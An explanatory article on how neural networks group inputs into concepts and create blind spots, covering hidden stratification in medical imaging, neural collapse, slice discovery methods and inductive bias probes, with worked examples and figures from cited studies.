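# Blind spots from the way AI systems divide the world into concepts, and how to test for them

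## What it means for an AI system to divide the world into concepts

Most current AI systems are neural networks. A neural network turns its input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into a row of numbers, passes the numbers through a series of layers that each compute new numbers from the old, and produces an output such as a label or a next word. Developers train the network rather than writing these calculations by hand. They run it on many examples and each time adjust its internal settings slightly, so that the outputs improve by some measure. A trained network handles many different inputs alike. For example, an image classifier may give every breed of dog the same label, and a spam filter sorts all email into two categories.

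A concept here is a group of inputs or situations that a system treats alike for some purpose. Grouping lets a system apply what it learned from old cases to new ones, but it also creates blind spots. A blind spot is a distinction that matters for a task but has no effect on the system's output across a whole class of inputs. A spam filter that treats every message about a bank transfer as fraud has a blind spot, because it will also discard every genuine transfer notice from the bank.

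The numbers that a network computes inside itself for a given input are its representation of that input. An embedding is a representation that serves as a summary of a whole input, so that a program can compare two inputs by comparing two rows of numbers. It helps to picture each row as an arrow from the origin to a point in space. With two numbers the space is a sheet of paper. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same. One can measure the straight-line distance between two points, or the angle between two arrows, and the usual measure of angle is cosine similarity:

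cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two rows, and the bottom is the product of the two arrows' lengths. The result is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Distance and angle can lead to different conclusions about how similar two arrows are. For example, the arrows (3, 4) and (6, 8) end 5 units apart, but their cosine similarity is 1 because the second is the first at twice the length.

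A system merges two inputs when it gives them the same or nearly the same representation, or generalises from one to the other as if they were the same. If the representations are identical, nothing computed from them alone can tell the inputs apart. If f(x) is the representation of an input x and g is everything the system does afterwards, then f(x) = f(y) implies g(f(x)) = g(f(y)) for any g. Adding layers or improving the decision rule therefore doesn't help unless the system also goes back to the original inputs.

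Exact merging divides the inputs into groups so that each input belongs to exactly one group. This division is called a partition. A coarser partition has fewer, larger groups.

### Eight mushrooms

Suppose there are eight equally common species of mushroom. Four are brown, and one of those is poisonous. The other four are red, and three of those are poisonous. If a system represents only a mushroom's colour, how much has it lost?

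Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, a comparison of the categories of people and language models, use this formula for the information that a partition keeps about individual items:

I(X;C) = log₂|X| − (1/|X|) Σ |C| log₂|C|

Here |X| is the number of items, |C| is the number of items in a group, and the sum runs over all the groups. The first term is the number of bits, or well-chosen yes-or-no answers, needed to pick one item out of the whole set. The rest is the average number of bits still needed once the group is known. For the eight mushrooms, the first term is log₂ 8 = 3. Either colour leaves four candidates, and log₂ 4 = 2, so the average still needed is (1/8)(4 × 2 + 4 × 2) = 2. Grouping by colour therefore keeps 3 − 2 = 1 bit out of 3.

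A rule that works from colour alone can give one verdict for brown and one for red, which makes four possible rules. The best of them calls brown edible and red poisonous. It passes the one poisonous brown species and rejects the one edible red species, so it misjudges 2 of 8. Calling everything edible misjudges four, and so does calling everything poisonous. The remaining rule, the best one turned upside down, misjudges six. No amount of further data about brown and red mushrooms gets the error below two. (Whether two errors of these kinds are really "best" depends on what they cost. A forager who minds poison much more than a thin supper, and who has only colour to go on, should throw all eight away.)

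Suppose we add gills as another feature, and the four poisonous species have white gills while the four edible ones have dark gills. Colour and gills together split the eight species into groups of 3, 1, 3 and 1, and no group mixes poisonous species with edible ones.

| What the representation holds | Sizes of the groups | Bits kept | Fewest species misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 0 | 4 |
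| Colour | 4, 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Gills | 4, 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Colour and gills | 3, 1, 3, 1 | 1.81 | 0 |
| The exact species | eight groups of 1 | 3 | 0 |

Grouping mushrooms by gills alone keeps one bit of information, the same as grouping them by colour alone, although gills are the better guide to whether a mushroom is poisonous. The formula therefore measures how fine a grouping is but not how well it serves its purpose. Accounting for purpose requires also measuring how much information the group gives about the question at hand. Whether a mushroom is poisonous is a one-bit question, since half the species are. Knowing the gills supplies the whole bit, while knowing the colour supplies about 0.19 of it. The information bottleneck, a method that Tishby and colleagues proposed in 2000, trades these quantities off, favouring representations that keep little information about the items in general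 and much about a chosen question. Shani and colleagues had no such outside question for everyday categories like furniture and birds, so they used a geometric measure instead, the spread of the embeddings within each group.

### Representations are continuous

The colour-only system has just two possible representations. A real network's representations vary continuously, and two inputs hardly ever land on exactly the same point. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove this for decoder-only transformers, the standard design for language models that write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. They fix two different prompts and treat the distance between their final representations as a function of the network's internal settings. Because that function is smooth in a strong sense, it is either zero for all settings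 or zero only on a set so thin that a random draw has probability zero of hitting it. They rule out the first possibility by giving settings where the distance is not zero, then show that ordinary training does not push a network onto the thin set.

Their experiments agree with the proof. Among 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, they found no two with the same representation in any model or layer they tried. They also wrote an algorithm that rebuilds the prompt exactly from one layer's representations at every position in the text.

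If only exact merging counted, language models would merge no two prompts. But a system can't use a difference it can't detect. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) examines prompts such as a long string of ones and the same string with one more. A transformer combines information from the tokens so far by taking weighted averages, with weights that always sum to one, so an extra copy of the same token shifts the average less and less as the string grows. The paper proves that, if information about position fades with distance, the final representations of two such strings become arbitrarily close as the strings grow. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, often in a 16-bit format, so once the gap is smaller than the rounding, the two prompts are merged exactly.

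In the open model Gemma 7B, the gap between representations of strings of ones came near the limit of machine precision at a length of about 50. When Google's Gemini 1.5, a leading model at the time, was asked for the last digit of a string of ones ending in a zero, it started to answer "one" at around 300 digits. Commas after every third digit kept Gemma's representations well apart in a copying task, and a hint to check carefully helped Gemini considerably. Barbero and colleagues saw the wrong answers in one model and measured the shrinking gap in another, so the link between the gap and the errors rests on their theory. The link is plausible and does not contradict the proof by Nikolaou and colleagues, which concerns exact arithmetic. The Nikolaou team's main search for collisions used Wikipedia, web text and computer code, where very long runs of a single digit must be rare.

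A model can also represent two tokens differently, but with a gap too small for it to use. *TIDE* (2026) put pairs of tokens into otherwise identical sentences and measured the distance between their representations in a Llama model with a billion parameters. For the kinds of pair it examined, the distance stayed small through almost the whole network, and for numbers it was small even in the last layer. A later layer could in principle magnify such a gap, but turning a difference of 0.001 into a difference of 1 means multiplying it by a thousand, and a layer that steep would also magnify harmless variation in other inputs. *TIDE* concludes that no feed-forward layer (the part of a transformer that processes each token's numbers separately) can separate such a pair without destabilising other inputs. This seems too strong mathematically, because a function can be steep in one narrow place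 and gentle elsewhere, but the risk to other inputs is still real.

So "the partition" that a network makes is only an approximate description, because the grouping depends on what reads the representation and how precisely. A program that compares embeddings by angle merges (3, 4) with (6, 8), while one that measures distance keeps them apart. Nearness alone doesn't give clean groups, because A may be within the chosen tolerance of B, and B of C, while A and C fall outside it. Researchers who want a partition have to impose one. Shani and colleagues used k-means, an algorithm that sorts points around a fixed number of centres, and set that number to match the number of human categories. A different number would have produced different groups from the same embeddings.

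### Why there is no neutral grouping

The system in the last row of the mushroom table merges nothing, so it can't judge a ninth species. It may look like the safest system because it keeps all three bits and makes no errors on the first eight. But to judge a new mushroom, a system must treat it like some of the old ones, which raises the question of which old ones the new mushroom is most like.

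Counting shared properties can't show which species are more alike if belonging to any possible group of species counts as a property. Satosi Watanabe published a theorem showing this in 1969. The eight species form 2⁸ = 256 groups, including the empty one. Any two species appear together in 2⁶ = 64 of these groups, because each of the other six species may be in or out. Two poisonous red species therefore share 64 properties, and so do a poisonous red species and an edible brown one. Watanabe called this the theorem of the ugly duckling, because by such a count an ugly duckling and a swan are as similar as two swans.

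The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the same count in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972). He argued that counting only the important properties doesn't solve the problem, because importance changes with context and interest. At an airport check-in desk, a bystander notices the shape and colour of the bags, the pilot cares about their weight, and the passengers care about where the bags are going and whose they are. Another of his examples shows how a system that groups by appearance can go wrong. Two glasses hold colourless liquids and a third holds a red one. The colourless liquids look alike, but one is water and the other is hydrochloric acid. The red liquid is water with a drop of vegetable dye, so a thirsty person who knew this would group it with the water.

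Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, finds it absurd that a raven should resemble a writing desk as much as it resembles a magpie. He considers counting only a sparse list of genuine properties, but argues that many such lists lead to the same problem. He instead keeps all the properties and weights them by how natural or important they are. Imafuku (2025), in *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work*, proposes a way to compute weights that gives more weight to groups that shorter computer programs can generate, so that groups with short descriptions dominate. These weights make some pairs more similar than others, while equal weights lead back to the ugly duckling result.

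Both proposals break the tie, but the choice of weights can still cause harm under either one. "Has a red cap" is about as short a description as "has white gills", but only the second is useful to a cook. If Blumson is right about naturalness, some groupings are better than others in general, but a natural grouping can still fail a particular task. Botanists have good reasons to put the carrot and the poison hemlock in the same family, but that grouping doesn't help someone decide which one to eat. A grouping is therefore wrong only relative to a task, and even sorting mushrooms by cap colour, which is a bad way to choose them for dinner, works well for a still life.

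The same freedom affects prediction. Goodman draws a few data points that lie on a straight line and asks where the next one will fall. A point further along the line resembles the earlier points, but so does a point well off the line, because some curve passes through it and all the others. Watanabe's *Epistemological Relativity* (1986) treats his duckling and Goodman's "grue" emerald as cases of one general theorem. Something is grue if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then, so every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. Examples alone never determine which prediction to make. A learner makes one prediction rather than another because of its inductive bias, the kind of rule it tends to adopt when the data allow several. In a neural network, that bias comes from the design and the training procedure, and the people who choose these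 seldom have a particular distinction in mind.

### Three findings that look alike

Suppose a mushroom identification app repeatedly labels a poisonous brown species as edible. A user sees only the wrong answer, which could have any of three explanations.

The distinction may not be encoded, perhaps because users photograph mushrooms from above, where the gills do not show, or because the network's early layers lose that detail. Retraining the app's last step would not fix this. The app needs other photographs, or a network that represents them differently. "Not encoded" here means that the representations of the two cases do not differ by enough, or in a regular enough way, for the rest of the system to act on the difference. This is weaker than saying the information is missing. Nikolaou and colleagues write that when attempts to read something from a language model's representations fail,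 "it is not because the information is missing". That is right for text in exact arithmetic, but their injectivity proof does not cover image networks, which they leave as an open problem.

Alternatively, the app may encode the distinction but not use it. One can then read the gill colour from the app's representation, but the verdict depends on the cap instead. Retraining the last step might be enough to fix this.

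The remaining possibility is that the observer has measured the model wrongly. Nobody can recognise white gills in a few thousand raw numbers, so researchers rely on instruments. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a chosen property from a model's representations. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite a model's representations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each entry, or latent, corresponds to one concept. Either instrument can seem to find a concept the model lacks, or miss one it has. If the white-gilled mushrooms in the test set all grew among pine needles, a probe for gills may be detecting the needles instead. A model may also encode gills even if the autoencoder's dictionary has no entry for them. Two-dimensional maps of representations can mislead too, because points that overlap on the map may be easy to separate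 in the full space. *You Do Not Fully Utilize Transformer's Representation Capacity* (2025) includes such maps of a LLaMA model's deeper layers, in which the representations of similar tokens often overlap, but it also tests the separation with a classifier. Finally, the test labels can be wrong. If someone labelled an edible mushroom as a similar poisonous species, the app would be marked wrong for identifying it correctly.

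## How coarse training labels hide subgroups that a model gets wrong

People divide a classifier's training examples into groups by labelling them. The label "lung cancer", for example, covers solid and partly solid tumours, whether in the middle of the lung or at its edge. A radiologist can tell these apart, but training on the label rewards a network equally for recognising any of them. A hidden subgroup is a meaningful group of cases within a label that has no label of its own. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) named this problem hidden stratification and showed how a good overall score can conceal a model's failures on such a subgroup.

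Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all n training examples:

R(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f is the classifier, xᵢ an input, yᵢ its label, and ℓ the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Every example counts equally, so a subgroup counts in proportion to its size. Suppose a hospital has 100 X-rays of broken hips, 95 with obvious fractures and 5 with subtle ones. One rule finds all the obvious fractures and none of the subtle ones. Another finds 89 of the obvious ones and all five subtle ones. The first gets 95 right and the second 94, so the first scores better on average, although it misses every subtle fracture. Easy cases have a similar effect. Once the classifier gets most cases right by using a conspicuous feature, most of the average loss is gone, and learning the harder cases reduces it only a little.

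*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2022) proves that a simple linear classifier can fail almost completely on a rare subgroup. In the paper's constructed data, as the subgroup's share of the cases with its label shrinks towards zero, the accuracy of ordinary training on the subgroup also falls towards zero. A classifier trained for the worst-off subgroup instead approaches perfect accuracy on it. The paper distinguishes this effect of rarity from inherent hardness, where a subgroup looks too much like cases with a different label. Knowing which cases belong to the subgroup can fix errors caused by rarity, but not those caused by inherent hardness.

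### Broken hips and collapsed lungs

The most direct way to find hidden subgroups is to complete the label scheme, which means deciding in advance which subgroups matter and labeling them in the test set. A radiologist on the Oakden-Rayner team did this for a network that detects hip fractures in X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital. The network had an AUC of 0.994. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.) The network found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones and 91.1% of the cervical ones, which run through the neck of the thigh bone. Cervical fractures were 81 of the 643 cases, but by these rates they made up about seven of the roughly 12 fractures the network missed.

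The team also examined MURA, a collection of bone and joint X-rays labelled only "normal" or "abnormal". A network trained on those labels had an AUC of 0.91 overall, 0.98 for images with metal hardware and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. Rarity doesn't explain the gap, because degenerative disease appeared in 43% of the abnormal images and hardware in only 11%. But many of the joints with degenerative disease were labelled "normal" in the training data. A radiologist who reviewed the images found that only 60% of the degenerative cases were labelled "abnormal", compared with 92% of fractures.

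Completing the scheme only works for subgroups that somebody thought of. The alternative is an error audit, in which a person looks for patterns in a model's mistakes. The best-known case of hidden stratification came from an audit of a model trained on CXR14, a public set of 112,120 chest X-rays. One label in the set is pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. A radiologist noticed that many of the pneumothorax cases the model missed had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. An untreated pneumothorax can kill, whereas patients who already have a drain are usually out of danger.

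The radiologist then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set by whether a drain was visible, and 80% had one. The model's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without. (If all three figures used the same negative cases, the overall AUC should be about 0.91, the average weighted by the number of cases. The paper does not explain the difference.) When the model reported a pneumothorax, it was right 90% of the time on films with a drain and 60% of the time on films without. An AUC of 0.77 is well above guessing, so the model had learned something about collapsed lungs as well as drains. But it did worst on patients without a drain, whose care a diagnosis would change the most. Across their datasets, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subgroups.

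An audit depends on someone noticing a pattern in the mistakes, and a rare subgroup may produce too few mistakes for a pattern to be visible. The team therefore also used k-means to cluster the network's last-layer representations of all the test images with a given label, then compared clusters with high and low error rates. For pneumothorax, drains appeared in 17% of the images in the high-error cluster and 84% of those in the low-error cluster, so clustering largely reproduced the audit's finding. It failed on the bone X-rays, where the frequencies of hardware and degenerative disease each differed by no more than 4 percentage points between the clusters.

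### Clustering inside each label and retraining

Sohoni and colleagues turned this clustering into a training method called GEORGE. It first trains a network on the coarse labels as usual. It then takes the representations from the layer just before the output, reduces their dimensionality, and clusters the examples of each label separately. Standard clustering tended to miss small clusters, which are often the rare subgroups. GEORGE therefore also splits the data into more clusters than its automatic criterion selects, keeps the small clusters this reveals, and filters out spurious ones.

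Each cluster then stands in for a subgroup label, and GEORGE trains a new network to minimise the loss of whichever cluster is doing worst:

R_robust(f) = max over clusters c of (1/n_c) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The sum runs over the n_c examples in cluster c, so a cluster of 50 images can matter as much as one of 5,000. In the hip example, this objective would favour the second rule. The method also uses the worst cluster to choose which version of the network to keep from the training run.

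On Waterbirds, a benchmark where most land birds appear on land and most water birds on water, accuracy on the worst subgroup rose from 63.3% to 76.2%, while overall accuracy fell from 97.3% to 95.7%. On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, the task was to tell blond hair from other hair. The worst subgroup was blond men, who make up 6% of the blond faces. Accuracy on the worst subgroup rose from 40.3% to 53.7%, compared with 89.3% when training used the true subgroup labels. The 22-point gain in the abstract comes from a separate Waterbirds experiment, in which the data used to select the network contained more examples from the rare subgroups.

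GEORGE did not improve the classification of skin lesions. About half of the benign images in that dataset contain a brightly coloured patch, which makes them very easy to classify. Ordinary training gave an AUC of 0.957 overall, but 0.922 without the patch images and 0.875 on cases where doctors had needed a biopsy. Retraining with GEORGE's clusters or with the true subgroup labels left the biopsy figure almost unchanged, which suggests that these cases are inherently hard to classify rather than neglected in training. The clusters were still informative, because in 70% of runs one of them consisted mostly of benign lesions that had needed a biopsy, although the network had been given no labels for that subgroup.

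The table shows how well the first network kept the subgroups apart, using the cluster that best matched each one. Precision is the share of the cluster that belonged to the subgroup, and recall is the share of the subgroup that fell in the cluster.

| Hidden subgroup | Share of its label | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water birds on land | 5% | 0.19 | 0.91 |
| Land birds on water | 5% | 0.33 | 0.93 |
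| Benign lesions without a patch | 48% | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| Blond men | 6% | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| Blond men, using embeddings from another network | 6% | 0.93 | 0.68 |

The training labels didn't distinguish blond men from blond women, but 88% of the blond men ended up in one cluster. Only about one in seven members of that cluster were blond men. Embeddings from BiT, an image network pretrained on a much larger collection, isolated the blond men far better, and clustering those embeddings raised GEORGE's worst-subgroup accuracy to 87.3%. On the other datasets, BiT's embeddings worked less well than those of the original network.

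When a model does worse on one subgroup than on another, the distributions of its representations for the two must differ, because identical distributions would produce the same error rate. Sohoni and colleagues show that the larger the accuracy gap, the more separable the subgroups must be. For example, the model that relied on chest drains had to represent them. GEORGE's success therefore shows that networks often encode distinctions absent from their labels, but these may be distinctions that already make the output worse. The improvement after retraining is weaker evidence about the original network, because GEORGE trains a new one.

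### Neural collapse

There is also evidence that long training removes differences within a label. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained 480 image classifiers, across seven datasets and three common designs, and kept training them after they already labelled almost every training image correctly. As training continued, the last-layer representations of all training images with the same label shrank towards their average. The averages for different labels moved as far apart as possible, at equal angles. Measured from their common centre, the cosine similarity between any two averages approached −1/(C − 1), where C is the number of labels. With three labels, that is −1/2, an angle of 120 degrees. The classifiers also came to simply choose the label whose average was nearest.

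If neural collapse held exactly, it would merge every hidden subgroup with the rest of its label and leave GEORGE nothing to cluster. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) says that under neural collapse each class maps to essentially one code word, and information useful for other tasks, such as completing or segmenting an image, is "severely lost".

Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They merged the classes in pairs, such as aeroplanes with dogs and cats with ships, and trained a network on the five merged labels until its representations collapsed into five clusters. Each cluster contained two smaller ones, corresponding to the original classes. To measure how much of this fine structure remained, they split each merged label in two by clustering,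 without using the original labels, and trained a linear classifier to predict the ten recovered groups. It reached 93% accuracy on new images, nearly the same as a network trained on all ten labels. The fine structure was still visible after 1,000 passes through the training data.

Both results can hold because the standard measure of collapse compares the spread within labels to the spread between them, and this ratio can be small even when subgroups within a label are cleanly separated. Suppose two label centres are 100 units apart, and within one label the aeroplanes sit 0.1 units to one side of the centre and the dogs 0.1 units to the other. A classifier that picks the nearest centre will give both the same label, but a clustering program run on this label alone can easily separate them. The model then encodes the distinction between aeroplanes and dogs without using it. Unlike the drain,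 this need not cause any difference in errors, and the Yang team found separation even where the model was equally accurate on both classes.

The result has limits that matter for real labels. It appeared in two families of network, ResNet and DenseNet, but not in a third, VGG. It was also weaker when the merged classes were alike. When the team trained a network on the 20 official categories of CIFAR-100, each containing five related classes, bicycles and motorcycles became entangled, as did crabs and lobsters, although buses stayed apart from bicycles. Random merging of the same classes left them much better separated. Hospitals don't put aeroplanes and dogs under one label. Their hidden subgroups are more like crabs and lobsters, so the 93% figure probably overstates what a medical classifier preserves. (The evidence for the entanglement comes from two-dimensional maps, which can exaggerate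 overlap.)

Collapse on the training images also does not necessarily carry over to the images a deployed system processes. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that the representations of test images did not collapse in the same way. Papyan and colleagues had observed that accuracy on new images improved as collapse progressed, but *Limitations* describes several settings where more collapse was associated with worse performance on both new images and new tasks.

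The form of the labels also matters. *BioCLIP 2* (2025) describes a model that learns by matching pictures of organisms to text giving each one's place in the biological classification, so related species start with related targets. After extensive training, the model still represented variation in appearance within a species, in directions at right angles to those that separate species. Its developers conclude that it avoided neural collapse, and note that the theory of neural collapse usually assumes equally common classes and more dimensions than classes.

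### Searching for groups with high error

GEORGE looks for subgroups and then checks how the model does on each, whereas automatic slice discovery uses the model's errors to guide the search. A slice is a group of examples that share some attribute, and the aim is to find slices where the model does badly and that a person can recognise as one kind of thing. The best-known method, *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022), searches using embeddings from outside the model under test. For ordinary photographs, these come from CLIP, a network trained to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings.

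Domino assumes that each example belongs to one of several slices and adjusts the slices to make the observed data as probable as possible. The quantity it maximises is

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) · P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) · P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ

Here Sⱼ is a slice, zᵢ the embedding of example i, yᵢ its true label and ŷᵢ the model's prediction. The embedding term groups examples that look alike, and the other two terms group examples with the same kind of error, such as healthy patients whom the model classifies as ill. A larger γ gives the errors more weight relative to appearance. To describe a slice, Domino averages the slice's embeddings, subtracts the average for its most common class, and picks the phrase whose embedding best matches the result.

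Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test settings in which a model was known to fail on a particular slice of the data. Some slices were rare subgroups, some broke a correlation that the model relied on, and some had many wrong labels. The Domino method identified the right slice in only 36% of settings, though this was 12 percentage points better than earlier methods.

For finding slices in natural photographs, the classifier's own representations worked almost 15 percentage points worse than CLIP's or BiT's. The gap was much smaller for slices based on a correlation. This pattern fits the earlier evidence, because a network that uses a chest drain to make predictions has to represent it, but training on a coarse label doesn't reward representing a rare subgroup distinctly. Embeddings from other models help because those models were trained differently. But these embeddings also group images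 in their own ways, and Domino can't find a slice if they scatter its members among other images.

### Whether people can use the slices

After a slice of examples has been found, someone still has to work out what the examples have in common. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested this step with 15 computer science students. Each student saw groups of 20 photographs in which a model had often missed an object, such as a giraffe or a pair of skis, and described where the model seemed to fail. The researchers then gathered other photographs matching each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those photographs was at least 20 percentage points below its overall accuracy for that object.

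Among the 136 descriptions the researchers could check, 73% of those for slices from Domino were correct, compared with 49% for slices from PlaneSpot, another slice discovery method. The figure was 35% for a random selection of the model's mistakes. Only Domino's advantage over the random selection was statistically significant. The researchers used CLIP to find the matching photographs, which may have helped Domino somewhat because it normally uses CLIP too.

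The number of photographs in a slice that fitted a student's description had almost no correlation with whether the description was correct. The researchers suggest that this is because the algorithms select for errors, so they can return an unrepresentative sample of a group. For example, a slice might show giraffes behind trees that the model missed, even though it finds most other giraffes behind trees. Students also described the same slice differently. Three students saw each slice, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the slices from the two algorithms. They agreed on "broccoli on pizza", but for 30% of slices they gave three different answers. A description is therefore a hypothesis that needs testing on new examples before anyone spends money on fixing the model.

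Some newer methods build in such a test or give a more specific diagnosis. *GH-ESD* (2025) extends slice discovery to models that locate or outline objects, and checks proposed failure patterns statistically. *CB-SLICE* (2026) uses concept bottleneck models, which first predict a list of named concepts and then predict the label from those, so it can separate two kinds of failure. In the mushroom example, the model might mistake white gills for dark ones, or it might recognise both the brown cap and the white gills but rarely have seen them together. The first failure calls for better recognition of gills, and the second for more examples of the combination. The method requires training a bottleneck model with a suitable list of concepts. Other successors use text, such as LADDER, which *CASPER* (2026) describes as retrieving sentences that point to the attributes behind a model's errors.

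### Medical images in 2025 and 2026

Hospitals usually check a model's performance by age, sex and other information in the patient record. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a simplified version of Domino finds larger performance differences between groups than these checks do. This version forms groups without the true labels, so a hospital could apply it to new patients before their diagnoses are known.

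In the first test, chest X-rays were given two artificial marks, a hospital tag and bright vertical lines, each more common on films with an enlarged heart. The conventional analysis had information only about the lines, so it missed the much larger gap that the tag caused. The discovered groups recovered the model's accuracy on the hidden groups without using information about either mark. On unaltered chest X-rays, the model was around 90% accurate on most discovered groups but less than 60% accurate on some. Grouping the X-rays by recorded information exposed no such failures. The discovered groups didn't match age, sex or ethnicity well, so a standard fairness check would probably have missed them.

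The most extreme group came from skin lesions, with 721 benign and 17 malignant images and an accuracy of 5%. At that accuracy, the model must have classified at least 684 of the benign lesions as malignant. The size of this failure is hard to interpret because the method forms groups partly from the model's predictions, which were heavily weighted in this experiment. A group containing nearly everything the model classifies as malignant will have low accuracy whenever cancer is rare. The groups also corresponded to the lesions' colour and area, which suggests that they reflect more than the predictions. The comparison with patient records is still uneven, because grouping by age or sex doesn't use the predictions.

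Bissoto and colleagues also replaced CLIP with BiomedCLIP, a foundation model (a large general-purpose model) trained on scientific images and their captions. BiomedCLIP was no better than CLIP at exposing the gaps on chest X-rays. The experiment used it to find hidden subgroups that other models, ordinary ResNet-50 classifiers, got wrong, so the result doesn't show how many such subgroups BiomedCLIP itself gets wrong.

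In medicine, discovered groups may be real but mean nothing to a clinician, according to *Beyond Metadata* (2026). It proposes CAPRA, which ties the groups to properties that a person can interpret and audit. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) argues that a network's representations often suppress the irregularities that make it fail, so clustering those representations can't reveal them. Small differences in how a machine took the image can lower accuracy without making the image look unusual to the network, so detectors for inputs that belong to no label may also miss these failures. The paper proposes looking for them in the frequency spectrum instead.

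## How training to predict the next step merges situations that allow the same moves

Training a model to predict the next step can group different situations together, as training on labels can, even though nobody sorts the examples into classes. Developers train language models to predict the next token of a text, and researchers train similar networks to predict the next move in a game or the next position of a planet. If two situations allow the same next steps with the same probabilities, the correct prediction is the same for both, so a model that treats them as one can predict that step as well as a model that tells them apart.

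Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether models trained this way also generalise by such groups. Their simplest example is a line of five positions, numbered 1 to 5. A marker starts at position 1. At each step it moves left, moves right or stays, with equal chances for every move that is possible. It can't move left from 1 or right from 5. The model sees only the list of moves so far and predicts the next one. These are the correct predictions:

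| Position | Left | Stay | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2, 3 or 4 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 5 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

The next-token partition groups states by the next tokens they allow. For this line it is {1}, {2, 3, 4}, {5}.

Later moves still depend on the exact position. For example, two steps left are possible from 3 but not from 2, because the first step from 2 leads to 1, where another step left is impossible. A model that never predicts an illegal move over a long sequence must therefore keep track of the difference between 2 and 3. A recurrent network, which carries a running summary from each step to the next, has to keep the exact position in that summary. A transformer can look back over the whole list at every step and count the moves again. In both cases, predicting the next move requires only three groups, so a model can encode the exact position and still not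 use it to generalise when it learns something new.

### The inductive bias probe

To find out which grouping a model generalises by, Vafa and colleagues developed the inductive bias probe. Despite its name, it is not a small classifier that reads a model's representations. It trains the model itself on new tasks and compares the results. For the line, it works as follows:

1. Toss a coin for each position to give it the label 0 or 1.
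2. Take 100 sequences of moves and label each one by the position where it ends.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the model on these examples, which means training it a little further.
4. Record the copy's predictions for a fixed set of other sequences.
5. Repeat with new coin tosses, until there are 100 fine-tuned copies.

The labels are arbitrary, except that in every dataset, sequences that end at the same position share a label. For example, "right, stay" and "right, right, left" both end at position 2. A model that generalises by position will always give these two sequences the same prediction, however the coins fall. The test checks only which inputs the model treats alike. It doesn't score the predictions as right or wrong, because a small dataset is compatible with many rules, as Goodman's points on a line were.

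Two measures summarise the result. Write φ(x) for the true state that an input x leads to, and m_D for the model after fine-tuning on dataset D. The inductive bias towards respecting state, R-IB, is how often two inputs with the same state get the same prediction:

R-IB = E[ 1(m_D(x) = m_D(x′)) | φ(x) = φ(x′) ]

The inductive bias towards distinguishing state, D-IB, is how often two inputs with different states get different predictions:

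D-IB = 1 − E[ 1(m_D(x) = m_D(x′)) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) ]

Here 1(·) equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over pairs of inputs and datasets. The coins for two different states agree half the time, so even a perfect learner would separate only half the pairs with different states. Vafa and colleagues rescale both measures so that 1 is a perfect score.

Neither measure is very informative alone, because a model that always predicts 0 has a perfect R-IB and a D-IB of zero, and one that guesses at random has the reverse. A model that generalises exactly by the next-token partition treats all sequences ending at the same position alike, so its R-IB is 1. It merges three of the ten possible pairs of the five positions (2 with 3, 2 with 4, and 3 with 4), so its D-IB is 7/10 if all positions are equally common.

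The real models merged situations less cleanly. On the five-position line, the transformer's top prediction was always a legal move, but its R-IB was 0.483 and its D-IB was 0.677. The D-IB is close to 0.7, but the low R-IB shows that the transformer also often separated sequences that end at the same position, which rules out clean merging. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, had an R-IB of 0.782 and a D-IB of 0.921. All the models scored well on lines with two positions and worse on longer lines, and the transformer consistently scored lowest. This may be because recurrent networks have to carry the position forward, while a transformer can work it out again at each step.

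### Othello

Vafa and colleagues ran the same test on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A model receives only the sequence of squares played, up to 60 of them, and predicts the next one. The state is the full board position, and many different positions allow the same set of moves.

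The team trained five kinds of network on 20 million games. They write in one place that about 90% of the top predictions were legal, and in another that nearly 100% were. Their results table confirms the higher figure, with 99.9% for the transformer and at least 99.2% for every other model.

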